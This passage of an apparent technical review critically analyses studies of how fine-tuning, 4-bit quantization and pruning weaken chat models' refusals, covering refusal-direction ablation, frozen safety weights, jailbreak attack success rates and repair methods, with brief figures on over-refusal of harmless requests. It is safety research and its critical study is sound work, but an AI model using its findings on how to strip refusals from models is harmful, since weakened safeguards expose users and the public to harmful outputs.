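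However, a float32 copy doesn't remove the effect of rounding. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that the bfloat16 copy of Qwen3 1.7B, which generates the training text, lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the float32 copy. In one test, a single update raised the float32 model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the bfloat16 model stayed at 19% for three updates. Weight changes too small to represent in bfloat16 can therefore greatly change behaviour.

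Rounding may also explain some of the overlap between runs. A weight's stored value changes only if the update exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size, so small weights change more easily. Two runs from the same model start with the same small weights and should tend to change the same ones, whatever the task. Both studies calculate chance overlap as if all weights were equally likely to change, so their chance levels are too low. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's matrices without changing its function. They take this as evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates, but a rotation also changes which weights are small. A better baseline would draw random weights that match the changed weights in size.

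The same bias makes these updates a poor guide to safety subnetworks, because SNIP and Wanda favour large weights, which are the least likely to show a change in bfloat16. To find out how the updates relate to the subnetworks, a researcher could restore the weights changed by safety training to their earlier values, one group at a time, and see which restorations bring back the harmful answers.

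## What later fine-tuning does to refusal

Fine-tuning a released chat model often weakens its refusals, even when the training data are harmless. Weaker refusals alone don't show what happened to the safety subnetwork. Its weights may have changed, it may have kept the same weights but received different inputs, or it may work as before while another part of the model overrides it.

Suppose a refusal component multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and a harmful request gives it an input of 3. It then adds 6 in favour of refusing. If the rest of the network adds 4 in favour of complying, the model refuses by a margin of 2. Fine-tuning can turn that margin into −1 in each of these ways:

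| What changes | Refusal component | Rest of network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | 2 |
| The component's weight | 1 × 3 = 3 | −4 | −1 |
| The component's input | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | −4 | −1 |
| A new route bypasses it | 2 × 3 = 6 | −7 | −1 |

The model's replies would be the same in the last three rows. Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning would detect only the weight change, and recording the component's output would miss the bypass. Freezing the component prevents only the weight change.

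### Freezing the safety weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instruction-answer pairs from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores. The table shows attack success on 100 harmful requests.

| Training examples | None frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
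| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The weights whose removal had ended most refusals came from roughly the top 5% by refusal score, so freezing 9.61% should have covered nearly all of them, but it made no difference. Even with two-thirds of the model frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success to 0.89. With 100 test requests, the gap between 0.89 and 0.94 could be chance.

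Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen weights. They are right that changes to the frozen weights can't explain the loss of refusal, since those weights kept their original values. But the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a bypass or changed the inputs to the frozen weights. Beyond the first layer, those inputs come from earlier layers, where many weights could still change. Freezing 67% of the weights left about 2.2 billion free to change, far more than a typical LoRA fine-tune trains.

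The protection seen with 10 examples may also have little to do with safety weights. Attack success fell gradually as more of the model was frozen, which is consistent with freezing simply slowing learning. If the protection depended on a small critical set, freezing only 9.61% of the model's weights should have provided most of the benefit. Freezing a random 67% of the weights, and checking how well the model learned the Alpaca answers, would test whether slower learning explains the protection.

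### Recognizing harm without refusing

If fine-tuning bypasses refusal without removing the model's ability to detect harm, harmful requests should still be recognizable inside the model. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, using three models that can write code. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models then complied with 97 to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. Linear probes on the late layers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, stayed above 0.97.

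Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the information may have moved to a different direction in the residual stream. They acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the original safety mechanism is intact. As with the attention heads in Llama 2, a good probe score doesn't show which parts of the model control refusal.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the residual stream at earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. After harmless fine-tuning, a refusal signal was still present, but a compliance signal overtook it in the late layers. The researchers then copied the final-layer activation from the original safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal had originally outscored compliance.

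They conclude that the final layer controls the switch. The logit-lens result does suggest a bypass, but the copying result is weaker evidence than the figure makes it look. The next word depends almost entirely on the final-layer state, so copying that state from a model that refuses should restore the refusal wherever the damage occurred. Copying from earlier layers is more informative, because if the fine-tuned model still complied after an intact middle-layer state was copied in, the fault would have to lie in later layers.

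Restoring the first word of a refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse, either. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on harmful code requests, then looked at 32 test requests where the model had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of them, it began to refuse but then produced harmful content.

### How the refusal direction drifts

Researchers can use the refusal direction to track how refusal changes inside a model during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models for ten epochs on a mixture of logical reasoning problems and general conversation. At several checkpoints they recomputed the direction in every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original.

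The direction drifted in all three models, and the largest shift came in the first epoch. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also considerable in the deep layers.

Du and colleagues suspected that the drift helps cause the loss of refusals, so they added a penalty for drift to the training objective. At each token of the training answers, the penalty grows as the residual stream's component along the original refusal direction, r·x, moves away from its value before fine-tuning. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the new tasks. A penalty about ten times as strong protected refusals further but somewhat reduced the gains on those tasks.

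This is evidence that the drift matters, but the penalty also restrains the model's activations in general, and anything that keeps a fine-tuned model close to the original should preserve some of its refusals. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal.

### Fifteen thousand harmless examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, examined the refusal direction's angle, size and causal role separately. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct to complete Python code, summarize German text and answer science questions. They trained on the three tasks one after another, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task.

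Attack success on HarmBench rose in every case, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. The order of the tasks mattered a lot. Training on science questions first raised Llama's rate only to 10.4%, but sequences that ended with science questions finished at an average of 47.7%. In some sequences, attack success fell again during the last task. In one Mistral run, it fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during training on code, although the code examples contained no refusals. This suggests that earlier training had not erased the refusal mechanism, but a model that has just learned to complete code might also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests.

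The researchers applied LoRA updates only to the attention matrices, so the study also served, unintentionally, as a test of fine-tuning with the feed-forward weights frozen. Several searches for refusal neurons found them in feed-forward layers. Any such neurons in these models kept their original weights, so the models must have stopped refusing because those neurons received different inputs, were bypassed, or both.

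Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested replay, which mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. The idea comes from research on continual learning, where a network often forgets one task while learning the next. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies it to chat models by treating safety as the first task and the customer's data as the second. The replay set here had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

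L = L_task + β · L_replies + α · L_match

L_replies trains the model to write the replies in the replay set. L_match is the average squared difference between the new model's and the original model's scores for each possible next token on the same examples. Setting each of α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training.

The researchers measured the refusal direction at layer 12 in Llama and layer 16 in Mistral. They then ablated each model's current direction while it responded to 60 other harmful requests. The share of refusals that depend on the direction is 1 − R′/R, where R is the refusal rate before ablation and R′ is the rate after it. The values in the table are averages over three task orders.

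| Model and training | Attack success | Cosine with original direction | Size of direction | Refusal rate, 60 requests | Share of refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 1.00 | 2.89 | 72% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 0.74 | 2.08 | 15% | −29% |
| With replayed replies | 1.0% | 0.72 | 2.44 | 99% | 19% |
| With matched scores | 46.7% | 0.98 | 2.92 | 70% | 32% |
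| With both | 7.1% | 0.96 | 2.85 | 94% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 1.00 | 2.77 | 97% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 0.89 | 2.43 | 64% | 65% |
| With replayed replies | 1.2% | 0.83 | 2.51 | 100% | 6% |
| With matched scores | 4.9% | 0.99 | 2.79 | 98% | 71% |
| With both | 1.4% | 0.99 | 2.76 | 95% | 54% |

The angle by which the refusal direction rotates is a poor measure of safety. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with replayed replies rotated the direction by almost the same amount, about 43 degrees, but one model then complied with 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%. A direction that hasn't moved suggests that the model's behaviour hasn't changed much, whether or not it was safe to begin with. Matching the original scores kept Mistral's direction nearly in place and preserved most of its original tendency to comply with harmful requests.

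Task-only fine-tuning seems to have weakened Llama's refusal mechanism without changing it much. Refusals fell from 97% to 64%, and the refusal direction turned by about 27 degrees and shrank by 12%. But ablating the direction still removed 65% of the remaining refusals, nearly the same share as before fine-tuning.

Replayed replies had the opposite effect. Llama refused all 60 requests, but only 6% of those refusals depended on the direction, and the figure was the same across three training seeds for one task order. The training may have taught the model a new way to refuse that doesn't use the direction. Or it may have strengthened refusal so much that the model could lose the direction's contribution and still refuse. In the earlier example, subtracting 6 reverses the decision when the margin is 2 but not when it is 10. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also point out that a different direction,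 or the same measurement at another layer, might account for the remaining refusals.

Mistral's figure of −29% means little, because the model refused only about 9 of the 60 requests after task-only training, and a few extra refusals were enough to produce it. Even in the original Mistral, ablation removed fewer than half of the refusals, which suggests that the chosen layer was not ideal.

When training included replayed replies, Mistral's refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Training on the tasks alone cut such refusals in Llama from 72.4% to 11.1%. Harmless fine-tuning had therefore made Llama more willing to answer questionable requests of every kind, not just worse at spotting the harmful ones.

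### Do safety neurons go quiet?

Tian and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They picked 1,498 to 4,524 feed-forward neurons per model that helped a probe recognize harmful requests, and followed them through 600 updates on harmful examples. Average attack success on three lists of harmful coding requests rose from 52% to 95%. Between 43.7% and 55.2% of the neurons became less active.

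Tian and colleagues repeated the training with a defence that keeps reinforcing refusals on eight fixed harmful prompts. The defence acts only on the model's output and does not select neurons. The average attack success rate was 23%, and 63.4% to 76.7% of the neurons whose activity had dropped in the undefended model were more active in the defended one. They call this a rebound and conclude that safety is a distributed property that can recover without each neuron being repaired.

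Both neuron results are about what chance would produce. If fine-tuning pushed each neuron up or down at random, half would become quieter, and in four of the five models fewer than half did. Chance could also produce the rebound. Suppose the neurons that fell in the undefended run moved up or down at random in the defended run, independently of that run and by similar amounts. Half would rise, and another quarter would fall by less than before, so 75% would count as rebounding without any recovery. The true baseline could be lower, because the two runs shared their harmful training data and their changes were probably not independent. Tracking randomly chosen neurons from the same layers would provide that baseline.

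The same study has better evidence of recovery for directions. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54.4 degrees in the undefended models and 20.4 degrees in the defended ones. The probability that a reply would open with a refusal was originally between 0.52 and 0.92. It fell to no more than 0.07 without the defence and was between 0.34 and 0.77 with it. As in the replay experiments, models whose outputs stayed closer to the original's also kept a more similar internal direction.

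### Safety neurons in a model's descendants

Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroStrike* that safety neurons identified in a parent model still mattered for refusal in 11 fine-tuned and five distilled descendants. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on a larger model's answers, so the neurons keep their original numbering.

This is compatible with a drifting refusal direction. The direction can turn when some of the components that write it contribute more or less, even if the important neurons keep their roles. Those neurons can also receive weaker inputs. The neurons kept a role in refusal, but the descendants had already lost some of their refusals before any intervention on their neurons. Attack success averaged 25.1% in the fine-tuned models, 23 points higher than in their parents, and 41.5% in the distilled models, compared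 with 3.7% in their parents.

The result is good evidence that fine-tuning seldom replaces the whole subnetwork, but weaker evidence that the subnetwork stays the same, because a list of neurons found in the parent can't include any that began contributing to refusal later. Searching each descendant again, and comparing the results with repeated searches of the parent, would show how many were added.

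### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless training data weaken refusal when they push the model from refusing to answering, and when the model learns this as a general habit instead of a narrow exception. They found that neither condition was enough on its own. If fine-tuning weakened refusal simply by overwriting an old skill, as the comparison with forgetting implies, almost any new task should do some damage.

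Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data did little to weaken refusal in their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on Alpaca-Cleaned examples, then had a judge model rate replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average scores on AdvBench were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00. Harmless data that met both conditions raised the averages to between 2.1 and 2.8.

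This contrasts sharply with Llama 2, where 100 ordinary examples from nearly the same source raised attack success to 0.94. The models here are newer than Llama 2. Wei and colleagues also identified refusals by matching stock phrases instead of using a judge, so some of the lost refusals they measured may have been refusals in different words.

But pressure to stop refusing can't easily explain the results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. They fine-tuned models on code, summaries and science questions, which contain almost nothing to refuse, yet a classifier applied to the replies flagged far more harmful answers afterwards. They used up to 15,000 examples, compared with 1,000 in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues. Gradual forgetting over a long run and a quick shift from data that train against refusals may both occur. If so, freezing a mask would not be expected to stop either,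 since both can change the inputs to the frozen components.

The weight changes revealed little about whether refusal had weakened. Wang and colleagues compared updates in one set of attention matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. The updates from harmless data that weakened refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with those from ordinary harmless data, but only 0.14 and 0.30 with those from two sets of openly harmful data. Most of the change came from learning the answers, whether or not refusal weakened.

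The timing of safety training may also matter. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes models that received safety training during pretraining as well as afterwards. Fine-tuning them on school mathematics problems increased attack success only marginally, while its effect on the other models varied widely. This could mean that early safety training spreads refusal over more of the network, but measuring replies alone can't confirm that.

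### Continued pretraining of a chat model

Some developers resume pretraining after a model's safety training, usually to teach it another language or field. No published study seems to have tracked refusal components through this process. The closest evidence is *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024), which trained Llama 2 7B chat on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and measured toxic language and truthfulness, but not refusal.

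The share of toxic replies hardly changed for English prompts, rising from 0.03% to 0.05%. For Chinese prompts it rose from 0.22% to 5.74%, still well below the 24.80% of the base model without safety training. Part of the rise is probably due to the language of the replies. The original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, and after the extra training it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. The rise may be due more to this switch to a language that its safety training had barely covered than to a loss of the safe behavior it had learned in English.

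Li and Lee also tried freezing parts of the model. Toxicity for Chinese prompts was 3.15% when they froze the attention layers and 3.31% when they froze the feed-forward layers, so neither type of layer seems to hold the behaviour by itself. Freezing the first ten layers gave 7.12%, worse than freezing nothing, and freezing the last ten gave 4.69%. An ordinary LoRA update at a low learning rate kept toxicity to 0.79%, but that model still answered most Chinese prompts in English. At ten times that learning rate, it answered in Chinese 91% of the time and toxicity reached 7.97%.

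## What quantization and compression by pruning do to refusal

Developers compress models to save memory and time, and they usually check only that general performance is preserved. Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, while pruning sets a chosen share of the weights to zero. If a few weights are responsible for refusal, the effect of compression on refusal should depend largely on what happens to those weights.

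### Rounding a group of weights

A 4-bit number has sixteen possible values. A common scheme divides each row of a matrix into groups of 64 weights, spaces sixteen values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest value. Storing a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit starting point for each group adds half a bit per weight.

Suppose a group has six weights, ranging from −0.30 to 0.45, so that the sixteen values are 0.05 apart. The table shows the weights after rounding and after two other changes of the same total size. The mirror image subtracts each rounding error instead of adding it. The shuffled copy adds the same six errors to different weights.

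| Input | Original weight | Rounded | Error | Mirror image | Shuffled error | Shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.11 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.01 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.01 | 0.46 |

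Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results gives 0.47 for the original group. Rounding raises this output by 0.08 to 0.55, the mirror image lowers it by 0.08 to 0.39, and shuffling lowers it by 0.02 to 0.45.

The same arithmetic applies approximately to refusal. Let F measure how strongly the model favours refusing a request, and let E_ij be the rounding error in weight W_ij. If the errors are small, F changes by about

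ΔF ≈ sum over all weights of E_ij · ∂F/∂W_ij

Each term multiplies the change in a weight by a gradient, as SNIP does, but keeps the sign. The formula predicts that reversing the sign of every rounding error will reverse the effect, that halving the errors will halve it, and that random errors will have effects in both directions that average close to zero.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

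Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested these predictions on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B in two settings. In the first, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue a compliant reply from its first eight tokens, which came from a copy of the model without its refusal direction. In the second, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the reply from the start.

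Every prompt went to both the original and the quantized model, and another language model judged whether each reply did what the user had asked. An 8-bit version, used as a control, changed the judge's label on 3 to 10% of the harmful requests, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled, so the overall compliance rate moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The net change in this rate is therefore the measure that matters, and the table gives it for the 4-bit versions in percentage points.

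| Setting | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply started for the model | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model starts the reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 points in Qwen2.5 and −10.3 points in Llama were statistically significant. In Qwen2.5, 68 of 562 replies became harmful after quantization and 33 stopped being harmful, a net increase of 35. In Llama, compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Kaya had first noticed the Llama effect on 200 other prompts, then predicted its direction and confirmed it on the 400 prompts.

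The 4-bit version of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%), so it didn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3 refused 8.6 percentage points fewer of these requests, so its refusals may have changed somewhat, although Kaya hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

With human labels, the Qwen2.5 shift was much higher, at +19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya, the only labeller, counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, while the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. This difference matters because 85% of the 4-bit replies hit the 128-token limit, many just as they began to comply.

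The larger figure also depends on very few examples. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's verdicts differed, and these account for only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. Most of the rest comes from a sample of 25 pairs that represented the 393 prompts where the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each pair in that sample moves the estimate by 2.8 points, so a net difference of about five pairs produces most of the gap. The human labels confirm the direction of the shift but not its size.

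### Same size of error, different pattern

To test whether the pattern of the rounding error mattered, Kaya built full-precision models with controlled errors. Three had shuffled errors, and three had random Gaussian errors of the same size in every row. The table shows the change in compliance in the setting where each model had shifted.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
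|---|---|---|
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| The rounding error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The results fit the first-order formula well. The effect grew almost in proportion to the real error, and the mirror-image errors produced effects in the opposite direction, although neither was significant alone. At half the real error, Llama was 5.8 points less compliant, but its average loss on harmless replies had risen by only 0.005 per token, so a check of general text quality would probably have missed the change.

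Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error, but six random errors are too few to show that rounding affects refusal more than other errors of the same size would. Two of the random errors moved Llama by about seven points, in opposite directions. The six random results for Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the shift from rounding is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5, the gap is nearly three standard deviations. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of random errors.

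Llama may also have a general tendency to refuse more when its weights change. Compliance in its shuffled versions fell by 4.8 points on average, about half the real shift. One possible reason is that shuffling within a group keeps the group's total error, which matters if the group's inputs tend to have the same sign. A different 4-bit format, MXFP4, lowered Llama's compliance by 16 points even though its errors were almost unrelated to those of the default format, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.07.

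AWQ, another quantizer, uses sample text to decide how to round. It reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 (+4.8 points) but not in Llama (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a popular format in the llama.cpp software, did not significantly shift either model. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general quality predicted which versions would shift.

A smooth change in refusal as the error grows is consistent with a mechanism made of many small contributions, but it doesn't rule out a small, sensitive subnetwork, because Kaya changed all the matrices at once. Rounding only the weights in a refusal mask, and then only the weights outside it, would distinguish the two possibilities.

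### An intact direction with a different refusal rate

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recomputed the refusal direction after compressing Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 3 8B. Quantization hardly changed it. Its cosine similarity with the original was 0.990 to 0.996 for 8-bit weights and 0.994 to 0.996 for AWQ, and the best layer and token position for measuring it stayed the same. Removing the direction still weakened refusal in the quantized models. They give this as the reason quantized models stay safer than pruned ones, but they report attack success only for pruned models.

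The direction can stay the same while the refusal rate changes. It is the difference between two averages, so any change common to both averages cancels. If quantization adds the same vector d to the residual stream on every prompt, then

(μ_harmful + d) − (μ_harmless + d) = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The direction is identical, but every prompt has moved along it by r·d. Suppose harmful prompts average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses anything above 4, including a jailbreak at 4.2. If quantization lowers every prompt by 0.5, the averages become 5.5 and 1.5, and the jailbreak drops to 3.7, so the model complies with it. The cosine similarity is still exactly 1. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the length of the direction, so the two averages could move closer together without changing it.

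Kaya looked for this kind of movement. At the start of a reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5's activations were lower along the original refusal direction than the full-precision model's, and 4-bit Llama's were slightly higher, consistent with their behaviour. But one of the Gaussian versions and the MXFP4 version lowered Qwen2.5's activations almost as far without making it significantly more compliant. Position along the direction is therefore only part of the explanation. Later layers, which quantization also changes, turn that signal into a reply.

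The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) examined six models just before they began to reply. They listed the tokens that each layer's residual stream made most likely, then counted those related to danger or refusal and those related to compliance. For each group, they calculated the probability that a random harmful prompt would produce more of these tokens than a random harmless one. In Qwen3 4B and 8B, quantizing the weights to 4 bits changed this probability by less than 0.01 for danger and refusal tokens, but raised it by 0.048 and 0.038 for compliance tokens.

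Their own tests of behaviour don't show the greater readiness to comply that they call the main vulnerability of quantized models. The share of harmful replies stayed at 4.8% in the 4B model and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in the 8B model. The internal change may have been too small to turn many refusals into compliance, or the token counts may reflect a change in how the model words its refusals.

### Why audits disagree

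Published audits have variously found that quantization reduces refusal, increases it or barely changes it. Kaya summarises several of them. Kharinaev and colleagues compared 66 quantized models and found no method that was consistently safest. In an audit by Kadadekar, quantization changed refusal by up to 57 points in some versions, but by no more than 3 in any Q4_K_M version. Such disagreements are to be expected if each version of a model has its own rounding error.

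Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned but Fragile* that storing the weights of Llama 3 8B in 4 bits raised attack success on HarmBench from 10.7% to 21.0%. Random noise at three strengths also raised it, to between 14.7% and 16.7%, whereas Kaya's random errors had no consistent effect in either direction. The difference may come from the size of the noise. Perplexity rose from 8.3 in the intact model to 9.0 after quantization, and to between 10.4 and 20.8 with noise. Errors that large can do general damage that the first-order formula leaves out and that doesn't cancel on average.

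The HarmBench judge's scores indicate that rounding harmed refusal more than noise that did much greater damage to the model's predictions. This supports Kaya's view that the pattern of the error matters, but the support is limited because two other measures of attack success were higher for the strongest noise than for rounding.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that every quantization method tested weakened refusal in Llama 2 7B chat and Gemma 7B. Its headline comparison exaggerates the effect of one method, AWQ. It compares an attack success rate of 42.4% for 4-bit Llama with 0.3% for the original, but only the first figure comes from an attack that varies how the model samples its replies. Under the same sampling setting, the original's attack success rate was already 25.1%, so the increase was about 17 percentage points.

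The other three methods they tested also fine-tune the model. With harmless training data, QLoRA, which trains LoRA weights on top of a quantized model, had attack success rates of 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. The other two methods' rates also changed by less than two points between 4 and 8 bits. If rounding were the main cause, doubling the number of bits should have helped far more. Most of the loss of refusal probably came from the fine-tuning.

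### Repairing the safety-critical weights

*Q-resafe* is also the name of a repair method that targets safety-critical weights. For each prompt, it labels the full-precision model's reply as better and the quantized model's reply as worse, then trains the quantized model on these pairs with DPO. The intended update is

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

where Q₀ holds the quantized weights, AB is a LoRA update, Quant rounds that update to low precision, and M is a mask of the weights with the highest SNIP scores. Chen and colleagues recalculate the mask every 1,000 updates because they expect the set of critical weights to change during the repair. They don't report how much it changes, which would have been direct evidence on component stability.

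To test the mask, they varied its size in 4-bit Llama 2. MT-Bench is a test of general conversation scored out of 10.

| Share of weights in the mask | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no repair) | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the first row and the rest to identifying safety-critical weights, but the first row has no repair training, and the last row, which uses no selection, gives the best result. The default mask covers most of the model, so it can hardly locate a sparse safety subnetwork. The top 20% achieved 70% of the full reduction, which could mean that those weights are special or only that training any 20% works fairly well, as training random rows did in *SafeEvo*. The ablation has no random masks to rule out the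 second explanation. It also doesn't support the idea that leaving other weights alone protects general ability, since the MT-Bench score rose with every increase in the mask.

The training may also change weights outside the mask. The published algorithm masks individual entries of A and B but then adds the whole product AB to the model, and each entry of A contributes to an entire row of that product.

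A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to a test of localization. They kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4, without any retraining. In the sampling setting where AWQ had raised Llama's attack success from 25.1% to 42.4%, attack success on this mixed model was 25.0%, so rounding the other weights did not measurably harm refusal. However, if they protected their default 60% of the weights, the model averaged about 11 bits per weight and most weights were not rounded, so protecting a random 60% might have worked nearly as well.

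SNIP may also be the wrong score for this purpose. Liu and colleagues quantized one layer at a time and measured how much the model's loss on safety examples rose. The layers where the loss rose most didn't consistently match those with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, which is a much larger change than rounding it. The damage from rounding also depends on how far apart the available values are in that layer.

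### Rounding with refusal in mind

Other methods build safety into the choice of rounding and don't look for safety weights at all. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, transform the model's weights before rounding so as to minimise

L = KL(chat‖quantized) − α · KL(base‖quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions towards those of the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second term pushes them away from the base model's predictions on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The calibration text is ordinary prose with no safety examples.

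With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench using the method, compared with 57.5% using the best existing method and 62.6% without quantization. The gains were only 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 points for Qwen2 7B. SafetyBench tests answers to questions about safety, so these scores don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. They train a linear classifier at each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, choosing scaling and clipping settings that keep its activations on harmless prompts close to their previous values and move those on harmful prompts to the side the classifiers label harmful. In Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on data with up to 20%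 harmful examples, the average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by less than one point.

The result suggests that refusal can return without anyone identifying the weights that produced it. It also shows how much rounding settings can matter, even at 8 bits, when someone chooses them for their effect on the model's responses to harmful prompts.

### Pruning half the weights

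Compression by pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least for ordinary text. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models on phones and other small devices, proposes that pruning breaks up the safety subnetwork because refusal is a tiny part of what a model learns, so the weights behind it are hard for a pruning algorithm to distinguish from noise.

In the small matrix used earlier to illustrate the scores, W₂₃ is such a weight. Deleting it would weaken refusal most, but it has the lowest Wanda score in its row for ordinary answers, so compression would remove it first. Such weights may be less common in a real model, because the safety-critical weights that Wei and colleagues identified scored near the top on refusals, and large weights tend to get high Wanda scores whatever the text. There seems to be no published count of how many safety-critical weights fall in the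 half that compression removes.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) is about models that an attacker has tampered with, but it also reports how often the untampered models complied with jailbreaks at different pruning levels. Wanda deletes low-scoring weights and leaves the rest unchanged. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to reproduce each layer's original output, according to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026). The last column shows results for removing two weights from every group of four, a pattern that some hardware can process faster.

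| Model and method | Intact | 20% removed | 50% removed | 2 of every 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, SparseGPT | 7.7% | 9.0% | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda | 7.7% | 9.3% | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 7.3% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda | 7.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% | 29.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, SparseGPT | 3.0% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Wanda | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 21.7% |

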